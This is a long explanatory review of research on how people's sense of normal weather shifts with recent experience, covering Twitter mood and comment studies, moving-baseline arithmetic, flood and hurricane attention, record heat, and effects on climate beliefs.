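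This suggests that people come to prefer temperatures close to those they are used to, but it does not show that southerners suffer less in real heat. The averages appear to cover the whole year, so a day 1.5 standard deviations above them may just be a warm summer's day. In London, even two standard deviations above the average is only about 28 °C. Every post mentioned the weather, so the scores partly reflect people's opinions of the weather as well as their general mood. Young and colleagues say their data series was too short to study how reactions change over time.

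In China, people in the cooler north reacted more strongly to hot days than people in the south, as we would expect if people adapt to their local climate. Days above 35 °C also lowered mood more in spring than in summer. The researchers suggest that such days are more unusual in spring, which would make surprise part of the effect. Alternatively, people's bodies may adjust to heat over a few weeks and lose the adjustment by the following spring. In that case, people could cope better as each summer went on without coping better from one year to the next.

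Very hot days seem to affect behaviour in every climate. *Extreme temperatures fuel online hate speech* reports that the temperatures with the least hate speech in American Twitter posts varied slightly between climate zones, depending on what was common there. Above 30 °C, though, hate speech rose strongly in all zones and across income groups. Data from sleep-tracking wristbands in many countries fit even less well with the idea that people adapt, since people in hot climates lose more sleep on warm nights than people elsewhere.

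*Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment* (Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison between countries, covering 1.2 billion posts from 157 countries. Temperatures above 35 °C lowered sentiment by 25.0% in low- and middle-income countries and by 8.1% in high-income ones. The posts all date from 2019, according to *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods* (Dizikes, 2025), so they show differences between countries, not changes over time. A CPH Tech Policy Brief reports a similar gap for 2015–2020, when local heatwaves raised the share of negative posts about ten times as much in Africa as in Europe.

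These gaps suggest that long experience of heat isn't enough to make it bearable, because poorer countries tend to be hotter. People there may have adapted in some ways but still suffer more because they work outdoors or can't afford to cool their homes. To separate the effects of income and climate, researchers would need to compare hot and cool places of similar wealth.

### Air conditioning and moving house

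Air conditioning is the most obvious way for people to cope with heat, but a few hot summers may not be what leads them to buy it. Baylis (2015) cites research from Mexico that predicted nearly every household would have air conditioning within a few decades, mainly because of rising incomes rather than climate change. Moore and colleagues would have trouble detecting this kind of adaptation because they compared places with different recent weather, and rising incomes would bring air conditioning to places whether or not they had a run of hot summers.

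How much air conditioning helps people's mood is also uncertain. In the Chinese data, people in cities with more air conditioners per household did not react significantly less to hot days. The researchers suggest that people without air conditioning at home may go to shopping malls or offices to keep cool. In the United States, about 87% of households already had air conditioning in 2014–2015, compared with 62% in China. Many Americans may therefore have got most of its benefit before the Twitter data began, leaving little further adaptation to find.

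Some people cope with the weather by moving. Noelke and colleagues point out that Americans choose where to live partly for the climate. If people who hate heat leave a warming county, those who remain will seem to mind heat less, even if nobody's feelings about it have changed. Moore and colleagues found no sign of this in their mood scores. But those who left may be happier somewhere cooler, and the model would not count this as adaptation to heat in the county they left.

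People can also change their routines. *No one likes it hot, but hotter cities adjust by staying active later* (2026) describes one such change in its title. Staying active later could protect people from the worst of the heat without making them any happier about it. Noelke and colleagues note that their measure of well-being includes the downsides of avoiding heat, such as long periods indoors, altered schedules and higher cooling bills.

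This may be why health studies have mixed results. Baylis (2015) cites evidence that air conditioning did much to weaken the link between temperature and deaths seen in the first half of the twentieth century. Young and colleagues, however, cite research on suicides and emergency department visits that found no adaptation to rising temperatures. A family that spends a heatwave in one air-conditioned room may be much safer than their grandparents were but still miserable by the end of the week.

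## How can a moving baseline hide steady warming?

If people judge the weather against the last few years, their baseline rises as the climate warms, so they compare the present only with years that were nearly as warm. A place could then warm by several degrees while each year seemed only slightly warmer than usual. Anyone can apply Moore and colleagues' formula for this moving baseline to a long temperature series, including a projection for the rest of the century.

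### The arithmetic of a steady trend

The perceived anomaly in year *t* is that year's temperature, *T*(*t*), minus the moving baseline, which is the weighted average of the temperatures two to eight years earlier:

*P*(*t*) = *T*(*t*) − (*w*₂*T*(*t* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*t* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*t* − 8))

Suppose the temperature rises by *g* degrees every year, with no ups and downs. The temperature two years ago was 2*g* lower than today's, three years ago it was 3*g* lower, and eight years ago it was 8*g* lower. The perceived anomaly is the weighted average of these gaps:

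*P* = 2*gw*₂ + 3*gw*₃ + … + 8*gw*₈ = *gL*

*L* is the average lag, or the baseline's average age in years. The result doesn't depend on the year *t*, so people find the weather warmer than normal by the same amount after ten years of warming as after a hundred. The anomaly from a fixed baseline is *gt*, which grows every year.

In an invented example, people in a town judge normal temperature by the average of the seven years from two to eight years ago, weighted equally, so their baseline lags by five years on average. The town warms by 0.06 °C a year, and each year's temperature also varies randomly around this trend, independently of other years, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C.

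The perceived anomaly averages 0.06 × 5 = 0.30 °C. Random variation affects both this year's temperature and the baseline. Averaging seven years removes most of the baseline's variation but not all of it, so the perceived anomaly has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 + 1/7), or about 0.53 °C. If the variation follows a bell curve, the perceived anomaly is below zero in about 29% of years, and residents find those years cooler than normal, however long the warming has gone on.

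Measured against a fixed baseline from the start of the warming, the anomaly reaches 1.2 °C after 20 years and 3 °C after 50 years. By the 20-year mark, fewer than one year in a hundred is cooler than the baseline.

The same town would look different to people with other baselines:

| Baseline | Average lag | Average anomaly | Years cooler than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to eight years ago, mostly two to four | 3.5 years | 0.21 °C | 35% |
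| Two to eight years ago, equal weights | 5 years | 0.30 °C | 29% |
| Last thirty years, equal weights | 15.5 years | 0.93 °C | 3% |
| Fixed, after 50 years of warming | – | 3.00 °C | Almost none |

The top row uses the invented weights from the earlier example of fading comment, which give 80% of the baseline to temperatures from two to four years ago. The study's own weights also favour those years, so equal weights probably make the warming look easier to notice than it would be. The warming is hard to notice because the baseline is short as well as moving. A moving thirty-year baseline would also produce a constant anomaly, but one large enough that nearly every year would feel warm.

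### A sudden jump

Now suppose the town's temperature jumps by 1 °C in a single year and stays there, with no random variation. Residents feel the whole degree that year and the next, because every year in their baseline came before the jump. Two years after the jump, the first warm year enters the baseline and the perceived anomaly falls to 0.86 °C. It then falls by a seventh of a degree each year until it reaches zero eight years after the jump, when residents find the weather normal even though the town is still a degree warmer than it was.

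Steady warming works like a small jump in temperature every year. Residents feel the latest two jumps in full and the six before them in part. Together these amount to five full jumps of 0.06 °C each, or 0.30 °C.

The same total warming can therefore be obvious or almost unnoticeable, depending on how quickly it happens. If the town warmed by 3 °C in one year, the perceived anomaly would be more than five times its usual variation. If the same warming were spread over 50 years, the average perceived anomaly would never exceed 0.30 °C. If the warming then stopped, that average would fall to zero within eight years and half of all years would feel cool, even though the town would still be 3 °C warmer than before.

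### Trend against variation

A moving baseline hides a trend when the trend's growth over the average lag is small beside ordinary variation. The full comparison is the ratio:

*r* = *gL* / (*σ*√(1 + *w*₂² + *w*₃² + … + *w*₈²))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of year-to-year variation, and the square root accounts for the variation remaining in the baseline. When *r* is zero, half the years feel cooler than normal. The share is 31% when *r* is 0.5, 16% when it is 1, and about 2% when it is 2. The ratio isn't specific to temperature, so the same arithmetic would apply to AI capability if people judged it against recent years.

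The example's 0.5 °C of variation is low for weather in one place. *Public Perception of Climate Change and the New Climate Dice* (Hansen, Sato and Ruedy, 2012) gives typical standard deviations of about 1 °C for local summers and 2–4 °C for local winters at middle and high latitudes. With the town's trend and equal weights, 39% of summers would feel cool at a standard deviation of 1 °C, and 46% of winters would at 3 °C. Winters have warmed more than summers, but Hansen and colleagues found that winter warming was still smaller relative to the season's ordinary variation.

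Single weeks vary even more. The spread of weekly temperatures in Moore and colleagues' cold sample fits a standard deviation of roughly 4.4 °C. With that much variation, about 47% of weeks would feel colder than normal despite the warming, compared with 50% without it. A resident could not detect that difference from a few winters.

Averaging over many places makes a trend easier to see, because a cold month in one region often coincides with a warm month in another. In *From local perception to global perspective*, Lehner and Stocker weighted local temperature anomalies by the number of people who experienced them. They found that, over longer periods, the share of the world's population exposed to warmer-than-normal temperatures rose steadily. But nobody experiences the whole world's weather, so people have to learn about that increase from someone who has combined the records.

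The example also assumes that each year is independent of the others, but real weather can stay cool or warm for several years. A run of cool years lowers the baseline, so an ordinary year feels warm afterwards, while the same temperature would feel cool after a run of warm years. These natural swings could make people think warming had sped up or stopped when the long-term trend had not changed.

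### The projection to 2100

Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 simulations of temperatures in the contiguous United States up to 2100. The simulations came from one climate model and used the same emissions, but differed in natural variability, such as which years happened to be cool. They averaged temperatures over each year and across the country, weighting places by their 2015 population, and compared each year with a fixed 1981–2010 baseline and with the moving one.

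The anomalies became very large against the fixed baseline but stayed only slightly above zero against the moving one. On average, 26% of years were cooler than the moving baseline. This is close to the invented town's 29%, but partly by coincidence. The study puts more weight on recent years than the town's equal weighting does, which by itself would make more years feel cool. The simulated warming must have been larger relative to ordinary variation to bring the figure down to 26%.

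The researchers conclude that anomalies from the moving baseline are "not clearly distinguishable from zero" throughout the century. This is a fair description of any single year, but people could learn more from many years together. Only 26% of years feel cool, compared with about half if there were no trend. If each year were a coin toss, about one decade in six would still have seven or more warm-feeling years, but fewer than 1% of thirty-year periods would have 22 or more. Someone who kept count could eventually work out that the climate was warming, but they would need to remember how each year had felt, including many that no longer affect their sense of normal.

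National averages make the warming look easier to notice than it would be for people in a single county, where the weather varies more. The projection also assumes that people in 2090 will adjust their baselines at the rate estimated from 2014–2016 posts, even in temperatures higher than any in the data. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently if such heat crossed a physiological threshold. For example, people might keep talking about summers when it was no longer safe to work outdoors.

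The simulations follow RCP 8.5, a pathway with very high greenhouse gas emissions that researchers now regard as too extreme to be plausible. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the emissions scenarios for the next round of international climate modelling. They write that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP 8.5, "have become implausible" given the costs of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They add that plausibility is a subjective judgement. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, had already chosen a lower pathway to represent a world without climate policy, and called RCP 8.5 the "worst-case" scenario.

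In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The median estimate of global warming by 2100, relative to the 1850–1900 average, was 4.9 °C in the old RCP 8.5 scenario, 3.3 °C in the new high scenario, 2.9 °C in the new scenario that continues current policies and 1.8 °C in the new low scenario. Warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 in the new high scenario, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

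Lower emissions would reduce warming but also make it harder to notice. If the invented town warmed half as fast, by 0.03 °C a year, it would be 1.5 °C warmer after 50 years instead of 3 °C. The perceived anomaly would fall to 0.15 °C, and the share of years that felt cool would rise from 29% to 39%. A projection with lower emissions should therefore put more than 26% of years below the moving baseline, if temperatures vary about as much.

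The effect would be strongest if temperatures began to fall. In Hausfather's results for the new very-low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8 °C around mid-century and then falls towards 1.5 °C. During that decline, people with a moving baseline would find more than half of the years cooler than normal, even though the world would still be at least 1.5 °C warmer than in 1850–1900.

### The winter of 2018–19

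Climate Central applied the moving baseline to the winter of 2018–19 and estimated that people in 159 of 239 places perceived too many cold weeks. Wind chills in the Midwest reached −50 °F (about −46 °C) that winter, but across the country December and January were warmer than their twentieth-century average. Climate Central and the researchers compared weekly temperatures from 3 December to 18 February with both the 1880–1929 average and a weighted average of the winters from 2011 to 2017.

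Climate Central calculated the perceived cold from temperature records and the study's weights, without surveying anyone. The result shows what people would have perceived if the formula were correct, so it isn't evidence for the formula. Researchers could have tested the formula by checking whether people posted more about the cold in places such as Hartford, where the two baselines gave different answers for many weeks, than in places where the baselines agreed.

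Using 1880–1929 as the baseline also makes the gap look large. In a place that has warmed a lot since then, some weeks that count as warm against that period would probably count as cold even against a recent thirty-year baseline. The figure of 159 places therefore reflects more than a century of warming as well as people's short baselines. People would also talk about a wind chill of −50 °F whatever their baseline.

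### Could people notice the trend in other ways?

People may know more about a trend than their everyday remarks suggest. A study of 89 countries found that people's perceptions of local temperature change corresponded to climate records. A question about change encourages people to think back over many years, which they have no reason to do when they complain about a cold morning. So people could use a recent baseline in everyday remarks and still describe the trend well when asked.

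Hansen and colleagues had hoped that people would recognise the change. They chose 1951–1980 as their fixed baseline partly because older people could remember it. They compared the climate of that period to a die with two sides for hot summers, two for average ones and two for cold ones, each pair representing a third of summers. In the decade before their paper, about 75% of summers over land counted as hot, equivalent to four or five sides of the die. One of the researchers had predicted in the 1980s that by the early twenty-first century the die would be loaded enough for the informed public to notice.

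With a moving baseline, though, people would keep raising the temperature they call hot. Suppose residents of the invented town call a year hot if it feels as warm, relative to their baseline, as the warmest third of years would without a trend. They would call about 55% of years hot, or slightly more than three sides of the die, and this share would not increase however long the warming continued.

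Accurate childhood memories would overcome the problem. A fifty-year-old in the town who remembered the weather at age ten would be comparing temperatures 2.4 °C apart, far more than ordinary variation could explain. But childhood memories are unlikely to be a fair sample, since a winter of deep snow is easier to recall than an average one. Many people also grew up somewhere else, and younger people have less warming to remember. King (2023) suggests that identifying who has experienced significant warming in their own lifetime may help explain attitudes to climate change.

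Changes in the seasons may be easier to remember than temperatures, because people can recall whether a pond froze without averaging anything. Hansen and colleagues point out that warming makes summer-like weather start earlier in spring and last longer into autumn. A gardener might therefore notice that the lilacs now flower before a birthday instead of after it. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may associate climate change more strongly with snowfall and the timing of natural events. People could come to treat early lilacs as normal too, but the Twitter study does not show how long that would take.

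A written record doesn't rely on memory. The University of Reading's *Want to 'see' climate change?* (2015) describes research showing that climate change can be visible in thermometer readings from a single place, even though local variation often obscures the trend. Someone with several decades of readings could compare the first ten years with the last ten.

Record temperatures, such as the hottest 1 June ever measured in a town, also last longer than a moving baseline. In an unchanging climate, a weather station with a century of readings would have about a 1 in 101 chance of breaking the heat record on any given date, which works out to three or four broken records a year. A higher average over many years would suggest warming.

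People seem to take some notice of these records. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, compared survey answers from 1,605 Americans with temperatures in their counties. People whose counties had more record heat days in 2022 were more likely to say excessive heat across the country was worse than in previous years, even after the researchers allowed for how hot the counties had been. The effect was small, at 0.008 points on a five-point scale per record day, and the average respondent had about seven such days. Nobody can feel that a day has broken a record, so the researchers think people learned of the records from news reports and conversation.

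## Do floods, heatwaves and record temperatures become normal as quickly?

Moore and colleagues limit their result to average temperatures. They write that people may be slower to see storms, droughts, wildfires and floods as normal, because these do more damage and are more noticeable. Most people can wear a heavier coat in a week 3 °C colder than usual, but a flood can ruin the ground floor of a house.

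Attention to disasters can fall in two ways. People talk less about a flood as the weeks pass, because it is over. They may also talk less about the fifth flood than they did about the first, even on the day it happens. Only the second decline resembles the temperature result, in which people commented less on a cold week as cold years accumulated. A town could stop discussing each flood within a month and still be just as alarmed by the next, and the same could be true of people's reactions to AI incidents.

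### How high does the tide have to be before people mention it?

Moore and Obradovich used posts about flooding to estimate the tide height at which people in each coastal county start to notice it. American tide gauges have official thresholds for minor, moderate and major floods, but a minor flood may be much more disruptive at one gauge than at another. Since 2004 the tide has passed the minor threshold on 25% of days at Wilmington, North Carolina, and on none at Bar Harbor, Maine. Long-term gauges are also sparse, with only about 132 along 3,700 miles of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts.

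The researchers found 473,000 Twitter posts from 237 shoreline counties that contained a word or phrase such as "flooded", "high water" or "storm drain". They matched each county to its nearest gauge and related the daily number of flood posts to the day's highest tide, allowing for rain, the month and the number of Twitter users. In simplified form, their model is:

extra posts = 0, if *h* is no higher than *A*

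extra posts = *b*₁ + *b*₂(*h* − *A*), if *h* is higher than *A*

*h* is the day's highest tide and *A* is the height at which people begin to react. *b*₁ is the sudden increase in posts at that height, and *b*₂ is the further increase for each unit of height above it. For each county the researchers tried values of *A* between the median tide and the 99th percentile, in steps of 2 cm, and kept the one that fitted best. They then defined a noticeable flood as one that raises the number of flood posts by 25%, which happens at the height:

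*T* = *A* + (0.25 − *b*₁) / *b*₂

For example, if posts jump by 10% at *A* and rise by another percentage point for each centimetre above it, flooding becomes noticeable 15 cm above *A*. If the jump is 25% or more, *T* equals *A*.

The model worked for 140 counties. In most of them, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the noticeable height from the official threshold for a minor flood. The noticeable height was clearly higher in two counties and lower in 22, which have more than 13 million residents and include Miami, New York and Boston. Many people may therefore live with disruptive floods that official measures do not capture. The researchers would expect about six of these 24 differences to arise by chance, but several of the counties are neighbours, so chance is a less likely explanation for those groups.

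The largest gap was near Beaumont, Texas, where people in two counties began to notice flooding when the tide was still half a metre below the official threshold. The tide never reached that threshold during the study, yet residents posted about cancelled school and unsafe roads on at least ten occasions. Nearly all of these floods came with moderate or heavy rain, and the researchers think high tides made them worse by slowing drainage.

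Wilmington is one of the two exceptions. Its gauge records a minor flood every four or five days, but residents notice one only about every two weeks. Most residents may never see these floods, because the official threshold there is the height at which water reaches one minor, low-lying road through undeveloped land. The gap may therefore not be due to normalisation, even though few places flood so often.

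### Did people get used to the floods?

The flood study gives each county a single threshold for March 2014 to November 2016, so it can't show whether people came to tolerate higher water during that time. It would also miss any county where people had stopped remarking on tidal floods, because it kept only counties with enough flood posts and only models in which posts rose with the tide.

Moore and Obradovich do report one hint, across the whole sample, that reactions fade. Minor floods drew a larger reaction when the previous flood was long ago than when it was recent. They warn that this could reflect either normalisation or adaptation, because people in places that flood often may have raised their roads or moved their parked cars. Unlike the temperature study, this one did not measure mood, which might have helped to separate the two.

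Measuring the time since the last flood also doesn't separate the two ways attention falls. Someone who posted about a flooded street last Tuesday may not bother when it floods again this Tuesday, but may well post about another flood next year. To show that people had come to see floods as normal, researchers would need to compare places with different numbers of floods over several years, and allow for how recently each place had flooded.

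### How long does attention to a hurricane last?

People stop talking about most hurricanes within days. In *Hurricanes and hashtags*, Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) tracked mentions of Atlantic hurricanes by name in the English posts from a sample of about a tenth of all Twitter posts from 2009 to 2019. A storm typically received 90% of its mentions in a year within one to four days, but this took 15 days for Hurricane Harvey, which flooded parts of Texas in 2017, and 175 days for Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico the same year.

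Maria killed more than 3,000 people and recovery was slow, which helps explain why people kept mentioning it. But the 175-day figure also reflects how little English-language attention the storm received at first. At its peak, the hashtag for Maria made up about 5 in every 100,000 words, compared with 46 for Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida that month. Many Puerto Ricans post in Spanish, and the storm had knocked out 95% of the island's mobile phone towers. Because the peak was so low, later mentions made up a larger share of the total.

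Hurricanes also affect how much people talk about climate change. Torricelli, Falkenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter*, counted posts containing "climate change" before and after 18 major hurricanes. In the places each storm hit, these posts rose by about 80% on average within three weeks, compared with the month before. By eight weeks, the increase was similar to that in places the storm had missed. The local averages are rough because eight of the 18 storms had fewer than 100 such posts from the affected area in the month before.

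These periods last days or weeks rather than two to eight years, but that doesn't mean people normalise hurricanes faster than cold weather. People would also stop talking about a single cold week soon after it ended. To compare the two, researchers would need to know whether a second or third hurricane drew less comment than the first.

The 2017 hurricane season offers weak evidence that a recent storm may make people more alert to the next one, rather than making it seem normal. People discussed Irma long before it reached the United States, and Arnold and colleagues suggest this was because Harvey had primed them to talk about hurricanes. However, *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans* cites earlier research which found that most posts about a hurricane tend to come before it arrives, so the early talk about Irma may have had little to do with Harvey.

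### Heatwaves within a single summer

*Social Sensing of Heatwaves* (Young, Arthur and colleagues, 2021) studied posts containing the word "heatwave" from one summer each in Britain, the United States and Australia. In each country, every additional degree multiplied the number of posts by a roughly constant factor. Britain produced the most posts, although its heat was the mildest. But its summer of 2018 was 2.7 °C warmer than average, compared with 1.6 °C for Australia's summer of 2018–19. This fits the idea that people react to how unusual the heat is, but the study can't show which years they compare it with.

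In London that summer, a hot spell from 2 to 7 August drew fewer posts than one a few weeks earlier, although only the August one met the official definition of a heatwave (three days above 28 °C in London). The researchers suggest that the earlier heat came as more of a shock and that people had not yet acclimatised.

British posts about the heatwave became more positive before the first temperature peak on 28 June, then gradually more negative. By the hottest peak, on 26 July, they were noticeably more negative than in June, so people did not seem to enjoy the heat more as they got used to it. The greater heat and several weeks of poor sleep may each explain some of the change.

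Londoners might react just as strongly to the first hot spell of the following year, so this decline over a few weeks can't be compared with one over several years. A Chinese study, *Spatial differentiation in public perception of peak summer heat*, suggests a way to measure the longer process. It fits a curve relating microblog posts about heat to the day's maximum temperature, and uses the curve to estimate each region's "heat tolerance", roughly the temperature at which attention to heat rises above its average. Researchers could repeat the estimate every few years. If a city's figure kept rising, its people would be taking less notice of the same heat, although this might be because they had adapted to it.

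People still comment on very dangerous heat. *Mining Social Media to Identify Heat Waves* reports that in India, the number of posts about heatwaves correlates strongly with excess deaths from heat. People may still be getting used to heatwaves, because the correlation could hold even if each one drew half as many posts as an equally deadly one ten years earlier, as long as the worst heatwaves still drew the most.

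### Disasters that keep coming back

The Covid-19 pandemic is a clearer example of people commenting less on an event as it repeats. *COVID-19 case prediction using emotion trends via Twitter emoji analysis* compares seven waves of infection in Japan. Covid's share of Twitter posts was 56–62% of its first-wave level in the second to fifth waves, 32% in the sixth, and 22% in the seventh, in the summer of 2022.

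Most of the extra attention had therefore disappeared in a little over two years, near the fast end of the two-to-eight-year range. But the waves came every few months, so people may have been responding to the number of waves rather than the time that had passed. In the temperature study, the number of repetitions and the number of years are the same, because the third week of January comes once a year. The Japanese figures also can't be used to separate normalisation from adaptation, because by the seventh wave most people had been vaccinated and an infection was less dangerous to them than it would have been in 2020.

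If people judge disasters as they judge temperatures, whether a disaster comes to seem normal should depend heavily on how often it happens. Suppose a town has a one-in-twenty chance of a serious flood each year, independently of other years. The chance that residents' baseline, the period from two to eight years ago, contains no flood is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the next flood would usually seem as abnormal as the last. If the yearly chance rose to one in two, the chance of a baseline without a flood would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1%.

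On this reasoning, rare disasters are slower to seem normal partly because they are rare, and would seem normal sooner if they became more common. Minor tidal floods are already becoming more frequent on the American coast, so people there may get used to them long before they get used to hurricanes. The calculation assumes that people give no weight to events more than eight years ago, which is doubtful for disasters, because someone who once had to leave home by boat may judge every later flood against that one.

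Posts also can't show whether people still expect another flood after they stop talking about the last one. Flood insurance purchases would be more informative, because a household that lets its policy lapse has probably decided that the risk no longer justifies the cost. House prices could also be informative if buyers demanded a discount after a flood and then gradually stopped. But if either effect faded over several years after a single flood, it would show how long people remember a flood rather than how quickly they get used to repeated ones, even if the period happened to match the learning period for temperature. Towns that had flooded repeatedly would be a better comparison, because researchers could check whether fewer households bought insurance after each flood than after the one before.

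### Record temperatures

Hyde and Albarracín found that local heat records made people slightly more likely to think heat was getting worse. Whether a hot day sets a record depends on its date. In Philadelphia, three days at 100 °F (38 °C) would break three daily records in the last week of July but none in the first week, because earlier heatwaves had already set higher records for those dates. Counties with similar heat can therefore have very different numbers of records, which let Hyde and Albarracín separate the effect of records from that of heat. They estimated that 16 record days shifted people's answers by about as much as the difference between a Democrat and a political independent.

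In the same analysis, people's answers did not clearly depend on how far their county's 2022 temperatures had been above its 1949–2021 average. We would expect this if people had forgotten the older weather, or no longer used it as their standard, and noticed long-term change only when someone pointed it out. But the margin of error is wide enough that unusual heat could have mattered as much as the records did. The effect of the records was also less certain when the researchers used the logarithm of the number of records instead of the number itself.

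Larson, Keys and colleagues (2026), in *Climate variability introduces uncertainty into future emissions pathways*, cite this work as evidence that record heat shapes how people perceive temperature. But the survey question only asked people to compare excessive heat across the United States with previous years, so it did not measure whether a record day felt hotter or whether people thought their own town had warmed.

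When Hyde and Albarracín analysed each month separately, records in January, February, April and September had clear effects, but summer records did not. A record in February may stand out more because people don't expect heat then, though the monthly estimates are rough.

The researchers asked about heat in only one year, so they can't tell whether people get used to hearing about records. If a local weather presenter announces several every year, viewers may start to see a broken record as a normal part of summer. A survey repeated over several years could test this by comparing how strongly people react to a new record in counties with many recent records and in counties with few.

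## Does a moving baseline change beliefs about climate change and support for policy?

The Twitter posts show only how much people remark on the weather. People can stop remarking on mild winters and still believe that the climate is changing, and they can believe that and still oppose a carbon tax. A moving baseline therefore affects climate policy only if unusual weather changes what people believe and those beliefs change which policies they support.

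Moore told WIRED that people can still come to believe in climate change despite her team's result, because they do not rely mainly on their own experience of the weather. She said that this experience alone will not "passively convince" them. American opinion at the time fits that claim. According to WIRED, the share of Americans worried about climate change had risen by 16 percentage points since 2013, to nearly 70%, and the share who thought humans were causing it had risen by 15 points, to 62%. With a moving baseline, steady warming would have felt much the same at the end of that period as at the start, so news, politics and disasters probably did more than ordinary temperatures to change people's minds.

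### Belief in warmer and cooler counties

Moore and colleagues made a first attempt to link the moving baseline to belief by comparing belief in climate change across counties with local temperature anomalies, measured from both a fixed baseline and the moving one. Belief was related to the anomaly from the moving baseline, even after they allowed for differences between states and for how much each county had warmed since the 1980s. On this result, residents of two counties in the same state that had warmed equally since the 1980s would tend to differ in their beliefs if only one county had lately been warmer than in the few years before.

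Moore and colleagues call this an initial investigation, and it is only suggestive. It compares places and does not follow beliefs as the weather changes. Counties in the same state can differ in politics, age and education, and any of these could produce the same relationship if it varied with recent temperatures. Neighbouring counties have similar weather, so they are not independent comparisons. The researchers also leave open whether people believe more in climate change where they remark more on the weather, which would link this test to the Twitter posts.

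Another team had already found something similar using temperature records. Pacific Standard's *Where People Don't Believe in Global Warming* explains that they took weather stations with at least thirty years of data and counted the days of the year on which the record high was more recent than the record low. In an unchanging climate, the count would be about half the days, or 182 or 183. A higher count suggests local warming, and a lower one suggests cooling.

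Kaufmann, Mann and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial heterogeneity of climate change as an experiential basis for skepticism*, found that this measure could account for differences between areas in the percentage of people who believed global warming was happening. The effect was weaker where record lows had outnumbered record highs since 2005. The researchers concluded that recent cooling can offset the effect of earlier warming on people's beliefs.

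This fits the idea that recent years count for more than older ones. But a measure based on thirty or more years of weather still helped explain belief, so older warming may affect what people believe even after they stop remarking on it. People may also have learned about the records from the news, as with record heat days.

### How long does a warm spell have to last?

Surveys repeated over several years give a better idea of how the weather changes beliefs, because the same place can be warm before one survey and cold before the next. *How do people update?* (Deryugina 2012) used Gallup polls from every March between 2003 and 2010, in which 7,847 Americans said when they thought the effects of global warming would begin. About 56% said the effects had already begun, and 13% said they would never happen.

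For each respondent's county, Deryugina compared daily maximum temperatures with averages going back to 1949. She then calculated the fraction of days that were abnormally warm or cold over periods ranging from a week to nearly a year before the survey. She controlled for the respondent's state, income, education and political ideology, and for changes in national opinion from year to year.

The temperature on the day of the survey had no clear effect. For each standard deviation of extra warmth that day, Deryugina could rule out a rise of more than one percentage point in the share of people who said the effects of climate change had begun. Abnormal weather generally began to matter when it lasted a month or more. For example, going from no unusually warm days in a 60-day period to 60 of them raised the share by 18.6 points, where "unusually warm" meant the top tenth of departures from normal.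 No real spell is that uniform, but at the same rate, six extra warm days out of the 60 would raise the share by about two points.

The estimates grew with the length of the period only up to about four months. A rational observer would treat a warm year as stronger evidence of climate change than a warm season. Deryugina therefore takes this as a sign that people judge by how closely the weather resembles their idea of global warming and neglect how long it has lasted.

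These results are consistent with a baseline of two to eight years. Deryugina looked at weather from the past year, which is too recent to affect the baseline found in the Twitter study. But she measured every anomaly from a long-term average, so her results cannot show whether respondents were using a shorter one.

A heatwave may lose its effect on belief within a year. Deryugina told the University of Illinois News Bureau that heatwaves had no effect on her respondents' beliefs, although ordinary temperature fluctuations from just as long ago did. Gallup polled the respondents in March, eight to eleven months after the heatwaves. Another analysis of American surveys found that heatwaves in the three weeks before an interview raised the share of people who believed in global warming by 5.0 to 5.9 percentage points. The surveys asked different questions, so forgetting may not explain the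 whole difference.

### Can one warm day change someone's mind?

Psychologists have found that a single day's weather can affect beliefs about global warming. In *Local Warming* (2011), Li, Johnson and Zaval asked people in the United States and Australia for their opinions about global warming and whether that day was warmer or cooler than usual. Those who thought the day was unusually warm believed more in global warming, worried more about it and gave more money to a global-warming charity. The donations are useful evidence because giving money is closer to supporting a policy than merely agreeing with a statement.

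People who already believe in global warming might be quicker to call a day warm. Li and colleagues tried to rule out some explanations of this kind with instrumental variable regression, which relies only on differences in perceived warmth that come from an outside cause.

Zaval, Keenan and colleagues (2014) found in *How warm days increase belief in global warming* that people give the present temperature too much weight and, when it is abnormal, overestimate how often similar days have occurred. This increases their belief in global warming and their concern about it. People tend to use whatever information comes to mind most easily, even if it is not very relevant, according to Live Science's *Why Weather Affects Climate Change Belief*.

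If a hot afternoon makes people remember the past year as hotter than it was, what they consider normal may depend partly on the day they are asked. The two-to-eight-year baseline would then be an average over many days and people, and any one person's sense of normal could be less stable than that average.

Deryugina suggests that she may have found no effect from a single day because of how the questions were worded. Many of the other studies asked how certain people were that global warming was happening, while Gallup asked when its effects would begin. A warm day could make someone surer of an answer without making them choose a different one. Even for a question about certainty, the effect Plumer quotes in *Do Our Climate Beliefs Depend On The Local Weather?* is small. For every three degrees above normal, Americans became one percentage point more likely to agree that there was "solid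 evidence" of warming.

A reminder can stop the day's weather from affecting people's estimates of how unusual the past year's temperatures were, which many people use to judge global warming. In *Eliminating the Local Warming Effect*, Druckman prompted some people to remember how the weather had felt over the past year, and their estimates did not depend on how warm that day felt to them. So people remember better information than they use unprompted. The prompt covered only one year, though, and people may find it much harder to recall how the weather felt in the 1990s.

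### Politics and memories of the weather

People can describe their local weather fairly well. Howe and Leiserowitz (2013), in *Who remembers a hot summer or a cold winter?*, surveyed Americans about the summer of 2010 and the following winter, and found that their answers correlated with actual local temperatures and rainfall. Howe's work in 89 countries also found that people could tell when temperatures were rising.

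But people's beliefs about global warming also affected what they remembered. In the American survey, Howe and Leiserowitz allowed for local climate and demographics and still found that people who thought global warming was not happening were significantly less likely to report a warmer-than-normal summer. The bias was weaker among people who were alarmed or concerned about climate change, who were not especially likely to call the winter warm, according to Climate Access. Memories of rain and drought did not differ significantly between the groups.

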